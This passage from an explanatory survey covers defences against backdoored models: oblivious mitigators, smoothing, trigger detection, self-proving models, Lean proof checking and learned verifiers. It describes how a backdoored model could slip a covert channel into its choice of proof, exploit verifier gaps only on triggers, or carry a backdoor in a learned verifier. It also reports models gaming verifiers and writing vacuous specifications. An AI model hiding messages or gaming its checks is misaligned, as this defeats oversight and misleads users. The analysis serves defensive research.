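The global mitigator uses the search for heavy Fourier coefficients from the previous section, but sends its queries to the suspect model instead of a prover. The inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings. The true labels must be close to a function h whose Fourier coefficients are all either zero or at least τ in absolute value. If h and the suspect model each have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)², their corresponding coefficients differ by at most τ/3. The parities with nonzero coefficients in h therefore have coefficients of at least 2τ/3 in absolute value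 in the suspect model, and all other parities have coefficients of at most τ/3.

Goldreich and Levin's algorithm can separate these two groups, so it returns the same list of parities whichever backdoor the model contains. The mitigator estimates the coefficients of the listed parities from fresh labelled examples and outputs the sum of the parities weighted by those estimates. The suspect model is used only to produce the list, which the attacker has a negligible probability of changing.

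For some functions, this takes much less computation than learning. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn functions of log n unknown bits from random examples alone, but the mitigator can correct models of them in polynomial time. However, the accuracy requirement is extremely strict. For yes-or-no labels, the suspect model's error rate may be at most (τ/12)², and for these functions the guaranteed value of τ is 2/n. With n = 100, the model must be wrong on fewer than three inputs in a million, which rules out a loan classifier that errs on 15 percent of applicants. The true labels must also differ from h on fewer than three inputs in a million.

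The local mitigators work with numerical labels. In the simplest case, the inputs are spread uniformly over a bounded convex region (one without dents or holes) of n-dimensional space, and the labels are close to a linear function. To find the clean label of a point x*, which the attacker may have chosen, the mitigator proceeds as follows.

1. It draws a random point x from the region and follows the straight line from x* through x to the boundary.
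2. It picks another point x′ on this line, with the probabilities weighted so that x′ is also uniformly distributed over the region.
3. It asks the suspect model for its values at x and x′ and extends the straight line through these values back to x*.
4. It repeats this many times, discards pairs that would magnify errors too much, and takes the median of the remaining estimates.

Suppose x and x′ lie at distances 0.9 and 0.8 from x*, and the model outputs 4.7 and 4.4. The value rises by 3 per unit of distance, so it must be 2 at x*. If the model's value at x′ is off by 0.01, the estimate at x* is off by 0.09.

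The magnification gets worse in higher dimensions, because almost all the volume lies near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, half of all points lie between 98.6 and 99.7 percent of the way from the centre to the surface. The two queried points are therefore often close together and far from x*. To guarantee an answer within δ, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on at least 99 percent of inputs. For n = 100, that error bound is 2,000 times smaller than δ. But the mitigator needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

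An attacker can still push the answer anywhere within the margin δ. To prevent the attacker from shifting the average answer, Goldwasser and colleagues add the assumption that the noise in the true labels is independent and symmetric around zero. The mitigator then compares the suspect model's outputs with some correctly labelled examples, estimates how the model's errors shift the result, and subtracts this shift.

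For polynomials of degree d, the mitigator queries d + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through them. The loss of precision is now at most a factor of 4(80nd²)^d, which is about four billion for n = 100 and d = 2. A better algorithm might lower this number, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that any mitigator that has to recover the true value must lose precision by a factor that grows like a power of n, with an exponent proportional to d.

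The argument compares two polynomials that are close at most points. For d = 2, these are the constant 0 and 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the centre of a ball with radius 1. They differ by 1 at the centre, but in 100 dimensions they differ by less than 0.03 at three quarters of all points. A model that always outputs 0 is therefore nearly accurate whichever polynomial is correct, and querying it can't reveal whether the value at the centre should be 0 or 1.

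### Why some structure is necessary

Any mitigator that only queries the model fails to beat retraining on at least one population. Goldwasser and colleagues show this by setting each input's label with an independent coin toss. One input's label then carries no information about any other's, so a query gives no more information than a labelled example. A learner without the suspect model can therefore match the mitigator's result using about as many examples as the mitigator used examples and queries combined.

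They also use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman about learning methods that must work for any distribution. A learner can collect a large enough sample and treat it as the whole population. Since it knows every label in the sample, it can answer all the method's queries itself. Access to a model that answers queries therefore saves essentially nothing, even if the model is perfectly honest. Mitigation is still possible in such cases, but it takes as much work as starting again. These results don't rule out a defender doing better by also reading the weights.

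### Why querying near the input is not enough

Randomised smoothing also queries the model at random points, but close to the input in question. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them and combines the outputs. This works well against adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that fool an honestly trained model.

Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper on planting backdoors analyses smoothing as a way to neutralise triggers. Smoothing works if the defender knows how far a trigger can lie from the original input and adds noise over a slightly larger distance. But if Snoogle knows what kind of noise the bank will add, it can design triggers that survive it, for example by making larger changes to the input. The bank could add more noise, but too much would make the classifier useless for honest applications too.

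*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* points out a more basic weakness of smoothing, which assumes that the model is right about most inputs near x*. An attacker who wants to control the answer at x* can corrupt the whole neighbourhood. This hardly affects average accuracy, because the neighbourhood is so small. In 100 dimensions, a ball with a tenth of the radius of the input space contains only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the space's volume. The queries in the linear and polynomial mitigators also depend on x*, but each one taken alone is distributed like an ordinary input. An accurate model therefore answers most of them correctly, wherever the attacker has put the errors.

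### Who chooses the input

Christiano and colleagues study a game in which a defender has to recognise a trigger. This game also concerns individual inputs, but it gives the attacker different powers.

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution and true labels | Nature chooses them | The attacker chooses them |
| Input to defend | The attacker chooses it | Chance chooses it |
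| Noise in the true labels | Allowed | None: a function in the class fits them exactly |
| What the defender has | Queries to the model, sometimes also correctly labelled examples | The model's full description and examples that the model itself has labelled |
| What the defender must do | Give the canonical answer | Decide whether the input is the trigger |

In the game, the attacker must choose the original function before the trigger is drawn at random. Otherwise it could choose a function that outputs 1 at the trigger and 0 everywhere else, then move the 1 to another random point. In either case, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a single point, along with an unrelated random input, so it could only guess which function it had been given.

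If computing time is unlimited, whether a defence can succeed depends on the VC dimension d of the class and the share ε of inputs affected by the tampering. The defence that learns the function afresh must use few enough examples to miss the tampered inputs, which limits it to about 1/(5ε) examples each time. It also needs many more than d examples to predict the original function reliably. It can meet both conditions only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, and Christiano and colleagues prove that no defence can do better by more than a constant factor. For example, if d points that the class shatters are all equally likely, the attacker can flip the label of just one, and the result is as plausible as the original.

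A backdoor that affects 2⁻¹²⁸ of inputs easily meets this condition for any network that fits on a computer, since d can't exceed the number of bits in the network's description. But the general method takes exponential time, and the impossibility result for circuits rules out an efficient method that works for every network.

The assumptions of Goldwasser and colleagues match the threat to the bank more closely. Snoogle doesn't control who applies for loans, but it chooses the triggers it sells. A defence against randomly chosen triggers doesn't protect against an application that Snoogle has rewritten for a paying customer.

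### How far this is from language models

None of the structural assumptions obviously carries over to a general-purpose language model. Prompts aren't uniformly distributed over bit strings or a convex region. A mitigator would need a set of prompts that each look ordinary and randomly drawn, but whose answers together determine the answer to the user's question. Algebra provides such a set for multiplication, but it's hard to see what could provide one for a request to summarise a contract or review some code. Asking the model the same question in several wordings is closer to smoothing, and an attacker could corrupt the answers to all of them together. Many requests also have no single correct answer.

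Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They leave open whether broader kinds of structure common in real data would also allow mitigation, and whether a defender could exploit a neural network's design or weights.

Christiano and colleagues raise a different problem for deceptive alignment, where the model acquires a backdoor in training without an attacker planting it. A defence that learns the function afresh is unsatisfying here, because a similar learning process produced the bad behaviour. Their game also assumes a random trigger, and the trigger may not be random in this case. They have more hope for what they call mechanistic defences, which examine how the model computes its answer to the input in question, as the depth check for decision trees does.

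One natural mechanistic defence would look for parts of the computation that receive an unusual pattern of inputs. Thomas Read found a counterexample among Boolean formulas, which combine bits with AND and OR. His backdoored formula gives a different output from the original on exactly one input, the trigger. But on random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so no combination is rare enough to reveal the trigger. Rewriting the formula in a logically equivalent form exposes a part that is active almost only on the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence might start with such a rewriting step, but acknowledge that they have few examples of mechanistic defences.

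## Models that prove each answer to a fixed verifier

Random queries can correct a model only if the right answers have a structure, such as linearity, that relates each answer to many others. Many tasks lack such a structure but have answers that are easier to check than to find. For these tasks, a user can require the model to prove each answer before relying on it.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call a model self-proving if it gives an answer and then proves to a verification algorithm that the answer is correct. The work appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 under the title *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. The model is the prover, and the verifier is a simple program that people write for one task and mathematically prove sound. Training never changes the verifier, and it is the only part of the system the user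 has to trust.

### An average for the model, a guarantee for every input

Suppose every input x has exactly one correct answer, F*(x). The model reads x and outputs an answer y. The verifier V then sends the model a question, receives a reply, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds before it accepts or rejects y. V must run in polynomial time and be complete and sound for every x. Completeness means that an honest prover always gets V to accept F*(x). Soundness means that no prover can get V to accept a wrong answer with probability above s, the soundness error.

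Neither condition is about the trained model, which Amit and colleagues measure separately by its verifiability. Verifiability is the probability that V accepts when x is drawn from a given distribution and the model supplies both the answer and the replies. A model is β-self-proving if its verifiability is at least β.

Verifiability is an average over inputs, so a model with β = 0.96 can fail on any particular input. Soundness holds for every input, including those an attacker picks, and for every prover that can't predict V's coin tosses, even a model trained to deceive or a prover with unlimited computing power that knows V's code.

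The model's guarantee is only an average over inputs because no training method can be expected to produce a prover that succeeds on every input. V accepts wrong answers with probability at most s, so a β-self-proving model is right with probability at least β − s, and high verifiability still implies high accuracy. The converse fails, since a model can answer almost every question correctly without being able to prove anything.

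V should also need less computation than the honest prover. Otherwise the user could work out the answer alone.

### The greatest common divisor

The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. Suppose a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. The model answers 18 and sends the numbers 4 and −5 as its proof. The verifier checks the equation

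4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 1,008 − 990 = 18

and then checks that 18 divides 252 (14 times) and 198 (11 times). All three checks succeed, so it accepts.

The equation rules out answers that are too small. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 · 252 − 5 · 198, which equals the answer, so no common divisor can be larger than the answer. The two divisions show that the answer is itself a common divisor, so it can't be too large.

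If the model answers 6, the divisions succeed, since 252 = 42 · 6 and 198 = 33 · 6. But 18 divides every number of the form 252a + 198b and doesn't divide 6, so no whole numbers a and b satisfy the equation. If the model answers 36, a = 8 and b = −10 satisfy the equation, because 2,016 − 1,980 = 36, but 36 doesn't divide 198. No proof exists for these or any other wrong answers, so the soundness error is zero.

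Mathematicians call the two numbers in the proof Bézout coefficients. The verifier checks them with two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, without querying the prover. An honest prover finds them with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps track of the remainders. For 252 and 198 this takes four divisions, with remainders 54, 36, 18 and 0. For numbers up to 10,000 it always takes fewer than twenty, so the task doesn't require a neural network. It is useful for testing whether a network can learn to prove that its answers are correct.

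### Training a model to produce proofs

The verifier outputs only "accept" or "reject". This verdict doesn't change smoothly with the model's weights, so a trainer can't apply gradient descent to it directly. Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train the model despite this.

Transcript learning has the model imitate successful proofs:

1. An honest prover convinces the verifier on many inputs, and the trainer records each exchange as a transcript, with the input, the answer, the questions and the replies.
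2. The trainer computes the probability that the model assigns to each token of the prover's messages, given everything before it. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, here a digit, a sign or a separator.
3. The trainer adjusts the weights to make these tokens more likely. It doesn't train the model to predict the verifier's questions.

In the version that Amit and colleagues analyse, the trainer also scales each adjustment by the probability that the model would have produced all the prover's messages in the transcript by itself. The average adjustment then follows the gradient of the model's agreement, which is the probability that it reproduces the honest prover's messages token for token. Raising agreement raises a lower bound on verifiability, because a model that reproduces an accepted transcript convinces the verifier, and it may also do so with a different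 proof.

The trainer needs an honest prover that runs in reasonable time, and cryptographers have designed proof systems with such provers for many problems. When a proof is hard to find, the trainer can sometimes start from the proof and construct a matching problem. For example, setting up some encryption systems requires a prime p and the prime factors of p − 1, which are hard to find if p is large. The trainer can choose some primes, multiply them and add 1, repeating with different primes until the result is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such problems may learn patterns specific to how they were generated and do worse on the problems users have.

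Annotated transcript learning adds the intermediate steps of the prover's calculation to the training transcripts. For 252 and 198, the trainer would insert the successive remainders and quotients before the coefficients 4 and −5, up to a fixed number of steps T. The trained model also writes out intermediate steps, and a simple program removes them before the proof goes to the verifier. Soundness is preserved because the verifier doesn't change.

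The other method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, doesn't need an honest prover. The trainer picks an input, lets the model answer it, and simulates the verifier's side of the exchange. If the verifier accepts, the trainer adjusts the weights to make the model's messages more likely; otherwise, the trainer discards the attempt. The average adjustment follows the gradient of verifiability itself. A model that never convinces the verifier learns nothing, so this method has to start from a model that can already prove some of its answers, which transcript learning can supply.

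### When transcript learning provably works

Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning reaches an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε if it uses at least

N = 4 · C² · B₁² · B₂² / ε²

transcripts. C is the largest number of tokens in a proof. B₁ limits how steeply the logarithm of any token's probability can change as the weights change. B₂ limits the size of the weights in some good model, one whose agreement is at least 1 − ε/2. The theorem assumes that such a model exists and that agreement is a concave function of the weights, which means that gradient ascent can't get stuck on a minor peak.

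The proof treats transcript learning as gradient ascent. Each step sums at most C gradients, none longer than B₁, and multiplies the result by a probability, so no step direction is longer than C · B₁. A standard theorem about concave functions then implies that after N steps, the model with the averaged weights has agreement at most C · B₁ · B₂ / √N below the good model's, which is ε/2 for the N above. The good model may fall short of perfect agreement by up to another ε/2.

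Doubling the proof length or halving ε quadruples the number of transcripts in the bound. A proof system with short messages should therefore be easier to learn.

Deep networks don't satisfy the concavity assumption, as Amit and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption can't hold over all possible weights, because a function that is concave everywhere and stays between 0 and 1 must be constant. The theorem can therefore apply only within a limited region of weights, and it can't be used to predict how many transcripts a real network needs. Amit and colleagues don't prove a convergence theorem for reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, which they leave to future work.

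These gaps affect how useful the model will be, but they don't affect soundness. If training goes badly, the user gets a model that rarely convinces the verifier. It still can't convince the verifier of something false, except with probability s.

### The experiment

Amit and colleagues trained a small language model, with eight layers and 6.3 million parameters, from scratch to compute greatest common divisors. They drew numbers up to 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, so that one-digit numbers were about as common as four-digit ones, and wrote them in base 210. Earlier work had found that networks learn this task more easily in bases with many prime factors, and 210 is 2 · 3 · 5 · 7.

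Transcript learning ran for 100,000 steps with 1,024 examples each, or about 100 million examples counting repeats. The dataset had about one million examples according to the paper's main text, but about ten million according to its appendix. The tests used 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
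| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

These figures come from the latest version of the paper, which isn't fully consistent about reinforcement learning. Its text gives the final result as 79.3 percent and the starting model's verifiability as 40 percent in one place and 48 percent in another. By either figure, reinforcement learning started from a weaker model than the one in the table's second row. The run also took four million iterations and more than a month on a single graphics processor, whereas each run in the study of annotations took about 75 minutes.

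With plain transcript learning, the verifier rejects about 397 of every 1,000 answers. Only about 12 of the 1,000 are wrong, so most of the rejected answers are correct but have faulty proofs. With annotations, the verifier rejects about 40 of every 1,000 answers, of which 14 are wrong and 26 are correct. The mathematics of Bézout coefficients guarantees that it accepts no wrong answers in either case.

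For every T they tried, Amit and colleagues found that models trained with annotations proved a larger share of answers than the estimated share of pairs on which the Euclidean algorithm finishes within T steps. A model that had only learned to copy out the algorithm's steps would fail on every pair that needs more than T, so it would not exceed that share. They also tested 68 bases and found that those with more distinct prime factors gave higher verifiability, though only by a few percentage points.

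This is a small experiment on a task that a pocket calculator can do. Evidence that the training method works on a larger scale comes from its later use in large language models, under the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Paradise (2026), a co-author of the original paper, traces this use in the lecture *Self-Proving Models*, beginning with a model called Tülu 3 in November 2024. Paradise also observes that the verifiers in this later work have rarely been provably sound. Its success shows that models can learn to satisfy a verifier, but this gives little assurance to a user whose verifier accepts wrong answers.

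### What happens to a backdoor

Suppose Snoogle sells a self-proving model for greatest common divisors of very long numbers and hides a signature backdoor in it. On ordinary inputs the model gives correct answers with valid proofs, but on inputs with the trigger it outputs whatever Snoogle wants. Snoogle knows the verifier's code and can use as much computing power as it likes to construct a false proof for the false answer.

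Soundness holds against every prover, including a model with a backdoor. A trigger can make the model fail to prove its answer, but it can't make the verifier accept a wrong one, except with probability s.

This argument doesn't depend on how well Snoogle has hidden the backdoor. In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, for example, adding the key to an input barely changes the output, but the verifier will still reject that output if it is wrong for the new input. The verifier will also reject wrong outputs if Snoogle planted the backdoor by poisoning the data or rigging the random coins, or if they come from mistakes that nobody planted. The user doesn't have to inspect the weights, know anything about the training, or assume that the model is accurate on average.

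Unlike in PAC verification, the claim here is that y is the right answer for x, so it is false whenever a trigger produces a wrong answer.

To get this protection, the user has to run the verifier on every answer that matters, on a computer that Snoogle doesn't control. If the soundness error s isn't zero, the number of attempts matters too. Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose verifier rejects an answer can ask the model again. If s is one in a million, an attacker who could trigger a million attempts would have up to a 63 percent chance of getting a wrong answer accepted. Running the verifier twice on each answer, with fresh coins, and accepting only if both runs accept lowers the error to one in a trillion per attempt.

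### What a trigger can still do

Snoogle can still decide who gets no answer. A trigger can make the model output a worthless proof, which the verifier will then reject. Because triggers are rare, this has practically no effect on the model's measured verifiability. If the model already fails on 4 percent of ordinary inputs, a few extra rejections won't stand out.

The damage depends on what the user does after a rejection. A user who accepts the unproved answer anyway is as exposed to the backdoor as if there were no verifier. If the user refuses every application that lacks a valid proof, Snoogle can get any application refused by turning it into a trigger. The user is safer falling back on a slower method it trusts, or on a model from another supplier. The same verifier works for both suppliers because its soundness doesn't depend on the prover.

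Snoogle can also choose among answers if a question has several acceptable ones. Amit and colleagues extend their definition to this case with a loss function that measures how far an answer is from being correct. The verifier then only has to reject answers whose loss exceeds a threshold. One of their examples is counting the primes up to a number below a billion. If the user tolerates an error of 1,000 in either direction, up to 2,001 answers are acceptable, and a trigger can determine which one the model gives.

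This hardly matters for a count of primes, but it could matter a great deal for other problems. Suppose a delivery company asks for any route within 2 percent of the shortest. A trigger could make the model choose a qualifying route that passes a particular toll station. Or suppose a company setting up an encryption system asks for a large prime p and the factors of p − 1. Snoogle could have the model return a prime for which Snoogle has already done most of the work needed to break the encryption. Both answers would be correct by the verifier's definition. The user could instead ask for a unique answer, such as the smallest suitable prime, but would then need a proof that no smaller one exists, which may be much harder to check.

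Even if only one answer is correct, it may have many valid proofs, and a model can hide a message in its choice of proof. For 252 and 198, the coefficients 4 and −5 work, and so do 15 and −19, because 3,780 − 3,762 is also 18. In general, 4 + 11k and −5 − 14k work for any whole number k. A model that picks k from 1,024 possibilities can send 10 bits with each proof to anyone who knows the code. If the model has confidential data in its input and the user passes the proofs on to others, the proofs could leak that data.

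For greatest common divisors, the verifier can close the leak by also requiring the first coefficient to lie between 0 and 10, which leaves only the pair 4 and −5. Other proof systems may not have such a simple rule for singling out one proof. The user could also delete each proof after checking it. But if an outsider can observe the result, the model can still send about one bit per question by either proving the answer or failing.

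### When the verifier checks the wrong thing

The verifier guarantees only that an answer meets its definition of correct, and that definition can be wrong. If the programmer of a verifier for greatest common divisors forgets to check that the answer divides the second number, the verifier will accept 36 for 252 and 198, with the coefficients 8 and −10. If a verifier for sorting programs checks only that the output is in ascending order, a program that always returns "1, 2, 3" will pass.

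Training against a flawed verifier makes this worse, because reinforcement learning rewards any output that the verifier accepts. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied models that had to work out a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with verifiable rewards stopped looking for rules and instead listed each train's label, which was enough to pass the verifier. A model that also writes the specification can make the check meaningless. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that models sometimes write specifications so weak that almost any program satisfies them.

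These models had no backdoor, but Snoogle could train its model to exploit the same gaps in the verifier only on triggers and to answer ordinary inputs correctly. Tests on ordinary inputs would then never reveal the gaps, so the bank should not let Snoogle write the verifier.

A verifier of this kind also checks only the answer, not how the model found it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that such a verifier can't distinguish an honestly derived answer from one that the model got by hacking into another company's answer key. The hacking may not matter to someone who only needs a correct answer, but it will matter to the other company.

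### Tasks without an efficient verifier

Adi Shamir proved that every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation. This includes problems that nobody expects to solve efficiently. But the theorem allows the honest prover unlimited computing power, which a model that has to produce the proofs doesn't have.

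The theorem also requires a precise definition of the right answer, which Snoogle's loan predictions lack. The bank could ask for proof that the model has followed a written policy, such as a rule that repayments may not exceed a third of income, but it can apply that rule itself, without a model. Self-proving models are useful when correctness is precisely defined and finding an answer takes far more work than checking it, as in factoring large numbers or building a timetable that meets a list of constraints.

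Even for these tasks, someone has to design a verifier and prove it sound. Amit and colleagues' methods also require a separate model for each verifier. Paradise lists as an open problem whether a single model could read the code of any verifier in a broad class and prove its answers to that verifier.

People often act as the verifier for tasks that no program can check, such as judging a legal argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies this situation and notes that the classical theory assumes a verifier that performs every check exactly. A human reviewer may skip or misread a step, and a model trained to win the reviewer's approval can learn which mistakes the reviewer tends to make.

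## Checking answers when no simple verifier exists

The verifier for greatest common divisors works only for that task, and someone had to design it and prove it sound. A single verifier can cover many tasks if the model writes formal proofs, which a general-purpose program then checks. Another option is to train a second model as the verifier. A correct proof checker is sound against every prover, but nobody can yet give that guarantee for a trained verifier.

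### One checker for all of mathematics

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Each step has to be precise enough for a small program, the kernel, to check mechanically. The kernel applies only the rules of logic, so the same kernel can check a proof about prime numbers or about fluids. A proof counts if Lean accepts it and it contains no additional axioms and no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

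This is an interactive proof in which the prover sends one long message and the verifier sends nothing back. If the kernel is correct and Lean's axioms are consistent, the soundness error is zero, because a false statement has no valid proof. As with self-proving models, a trigger can at most make the model fail to find a proof.

Lean can also check proofs about programs. A user can ask a model for a program and a proof that it meets a specification on every possible input. The user then checks one proof instead of every answer, and the proof also covers inputs that contain a trigger. Suppose Snoogle's model writes a program that calculates repayment schedules, and proves that the last instalment always brings the balance to zero. No hidden signature check in the program can make it break that rule. But the program could still make the whole debt due in the first month for customers whose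 applications contain a trigger, since the final balance would still be zero. To prevent this, the bank would have to require equal instalments in the specification. It would also have to trust the compiler and the runtime, because the proof assumes they work correctly.

Models now produce formal proofs in large numbers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

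These counts alone don't show whether the faulty papers were among those without a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worries mainly about the majority that Lean hasn't checked.

### What an accepted proof establishes

The kernel checks that a formal proof proves a formal statement, but not whether the statement means what the user intended or whether an accompanying paper gives the same argument.

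Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, use a school-level example to show that a formal proof can differ from the written proof it is meant to translate. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The faulty proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, which confirms the theorem but not the faulty proof that the user wanted to check.

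They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down after a smooth start. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof in September 2026. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m by those of another function up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because its bound uses derivatives up to order m + 5, and it comes from a different calculation.

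Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean proof gives no assurance about the paper's written argument, not that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

A user who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can ignore such differences. A mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one is more dangerous. If a dishonest model translates the user's question into Lean, it can alter a definition so that no object satisfies it. Every claim about such objects is then trivially true, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. The user must therefore write the formal statement, or at least read it along with every definition it uses. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but no program can do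 it completely. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

### When the checker has a bug

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", the keyword that marks an unproved step in Lean, but it was invalid. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition, so a malicious program could get it to accept a proof of any statement. The developers say they pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report, in an account quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

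The bug also got past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from a possibly dishonest source. A separately written checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs.

Less than a week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The provers that a checker has to withstand can therefore help find its bugs. In practice, the kernel's guarantee holds against any prover that hasn't found a bug. But once the developers fix a bug, users can recheck all their old proofs with the new kernel to find out which ones relied on the bug.

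### Training a verifier

Many useful claims have no formal statement. For example, a client may describe in ordinary English what a program should do, relying on common knowledge that nobody has written down. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games, in which two neural networks train against each other, one learning to convince and the other to judge. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues applied this protocol to language models in 2024. During training, the verifier became harder to fool, the honest prover became more accurate, and people under time pressure found the solutions easier to check.

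*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends these games to longer exchanges in which the verifier can ask questions. In the main experiment, the verifier must decide whether a Python program matches an English description of what it should do. GPT-4o plays the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini plays the verifier.

1. For each programming exercise, the researchers take two correct solutions and have GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them. The typical bug changes about seven characters, and the altered program must fail at least one test.
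2. The verifier receives the description and one of the programs, without the tests. It exchanges messages with the prover, then accepts or rejects the program.
3. The verifier does well if its verdict is right. The prover does well if the verifier accepts, whether or not the program works, so it has to be helpful about good programs and deceptive about bad ones.
4. The researchers fine-tune both models on the successful exchanges so far and play again, for eight rounds in all. Then they test the pair on exercises that neither model has seen.

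The verifier trained with a prover was around 11 percent more accurate than one trained without a prover. A version with two provers, which the verifier can question separately, improved accuracy by about as much. The researchers also ran every test case ten times and counted the cases that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had fewer such cases than the verifier alone, and the version with two provers had the fewest.

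The theory behind the game sets a much higher standard, based on the verifier's worst-case error. Let L₁ be the verifier's highest probability of error on any correct program, and L₀ its highest probability of error on any faulty one. The verifier tries to minimise L₁ + L₀, while the prover tries to minimise L₁ − L₀. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a pair of strategies is a valid interactive proof exactly when it is close to an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then gives its best response. They also show that equilibria of Anil and colleagues' simpler game, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier can't ask anything, are not always valid proof systems.

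But L₀ is a maximum over all faulty programs, and training includes only some of them. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding a third player that searches for inputs on which the verifier fails, but their experiments don't include one. They warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

### Why a low error rate is not soundness

Suppose the bank tests a learned verifier on 10,000 wrong answers, each with a misleading argument, and the verifier rejects them all. The bank can then be 95 percent confident that the verifier accepts fewer than about 3 in 10,000 wrong answers of this kind. That would be an excellent result for a product that faces ordinary mistakes.

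If Snoogle has a copy of the learned verifier, it can generate misleading arguments until the verifier accepts one, rather than relying on ordinary mistakes. If the true error rate is 1 in 10,000, this takes 10,000 attempts on average. Snoogle can then train its model to use that argument only on triggers, as it could with a gap in a hand-written verifier, and the learned verifier may fail on every trigger.

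Running the verifier again helps only if the new run can give a different result. When checking a matrix product, the verifier draws new random numbers each time, so a wrong product that passes once will probably fail a later check. A learned verifier's errors come from its weights, which don't change between runs. If it always gives the same argument the same verdict, repeating the check won't catch those errors.

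The errors can be common and well known. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites evidence that language models acting as judges agree well with people overall, yet favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. A prover can exploit any such preference. The paper therefore accepts a model as a checker only if someone can bound its chance of passing a false claim for every strategy the prover might use. A test of average performance can't establish that bound.

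The verifier may also carry a backdoor. Because it is a classifier with two labels, "accept" and "reject", the signature construction of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to it as long as its input has room for a signature. If Snoogle supplies both models, a paying customer's application can contain a valid signature that makes the verifier accept whatever the prover claims. The third player that Hammond and Adam-Day suggest might find accidental errors, but it wouldn't find this backdoor, because doing so would require forging a signature.

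### Small, separate and multiple verifiers

One of the bank's defences is to use a verifier small enough for people to understand, as Lean's kernel is meant to be. Being small offers less protection if the verifier is learned, because a four-layer network can check certain signatures and even a small network's weights are hard to read.

The bank can also train the verifier itself, with its own data and random coins. This keeps Snoogle from building a backdoor into the verifier's code, and it is probably cheaper than training the prover, because the verifier can be a much weaker model. But if the bank starts from a model that someone else trained, as Hammond and Adam-Day did, the verifier inherits whatever that model contains. Training in-house also doesn't remove the verifier's accidental errors, which Snoogle can look for by submitting applications and observing the decisions.

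Or the bank can use several verifiers and accept an answer only if all of them do. A single sound verifier is then enough to protect the bank from wrong answers, even if Snoogle built all the others. However, this method also rejects more correct answers. If each of three verifiers independently rejects 5 percent of correct answers, together they reject about 14 percent.

When none of the verifiers is sound, the benefit of using several depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three verifiers each erred on 1 case in 10,000 and their errors were independent, all three would err together only once in a trillion cases. But models that learned from similar data probably share many errors, and an attacker needs just one argument that fools all three. The Lean bugs show that adding a second checker can help, but that one proof can also fool two checkers. According to Lean, some kernel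 bugs affect users of comparator unless they also run an external checker such as nanoda. Yet Kumar's proof exploited different bugs in two separately written programs.

### Debate

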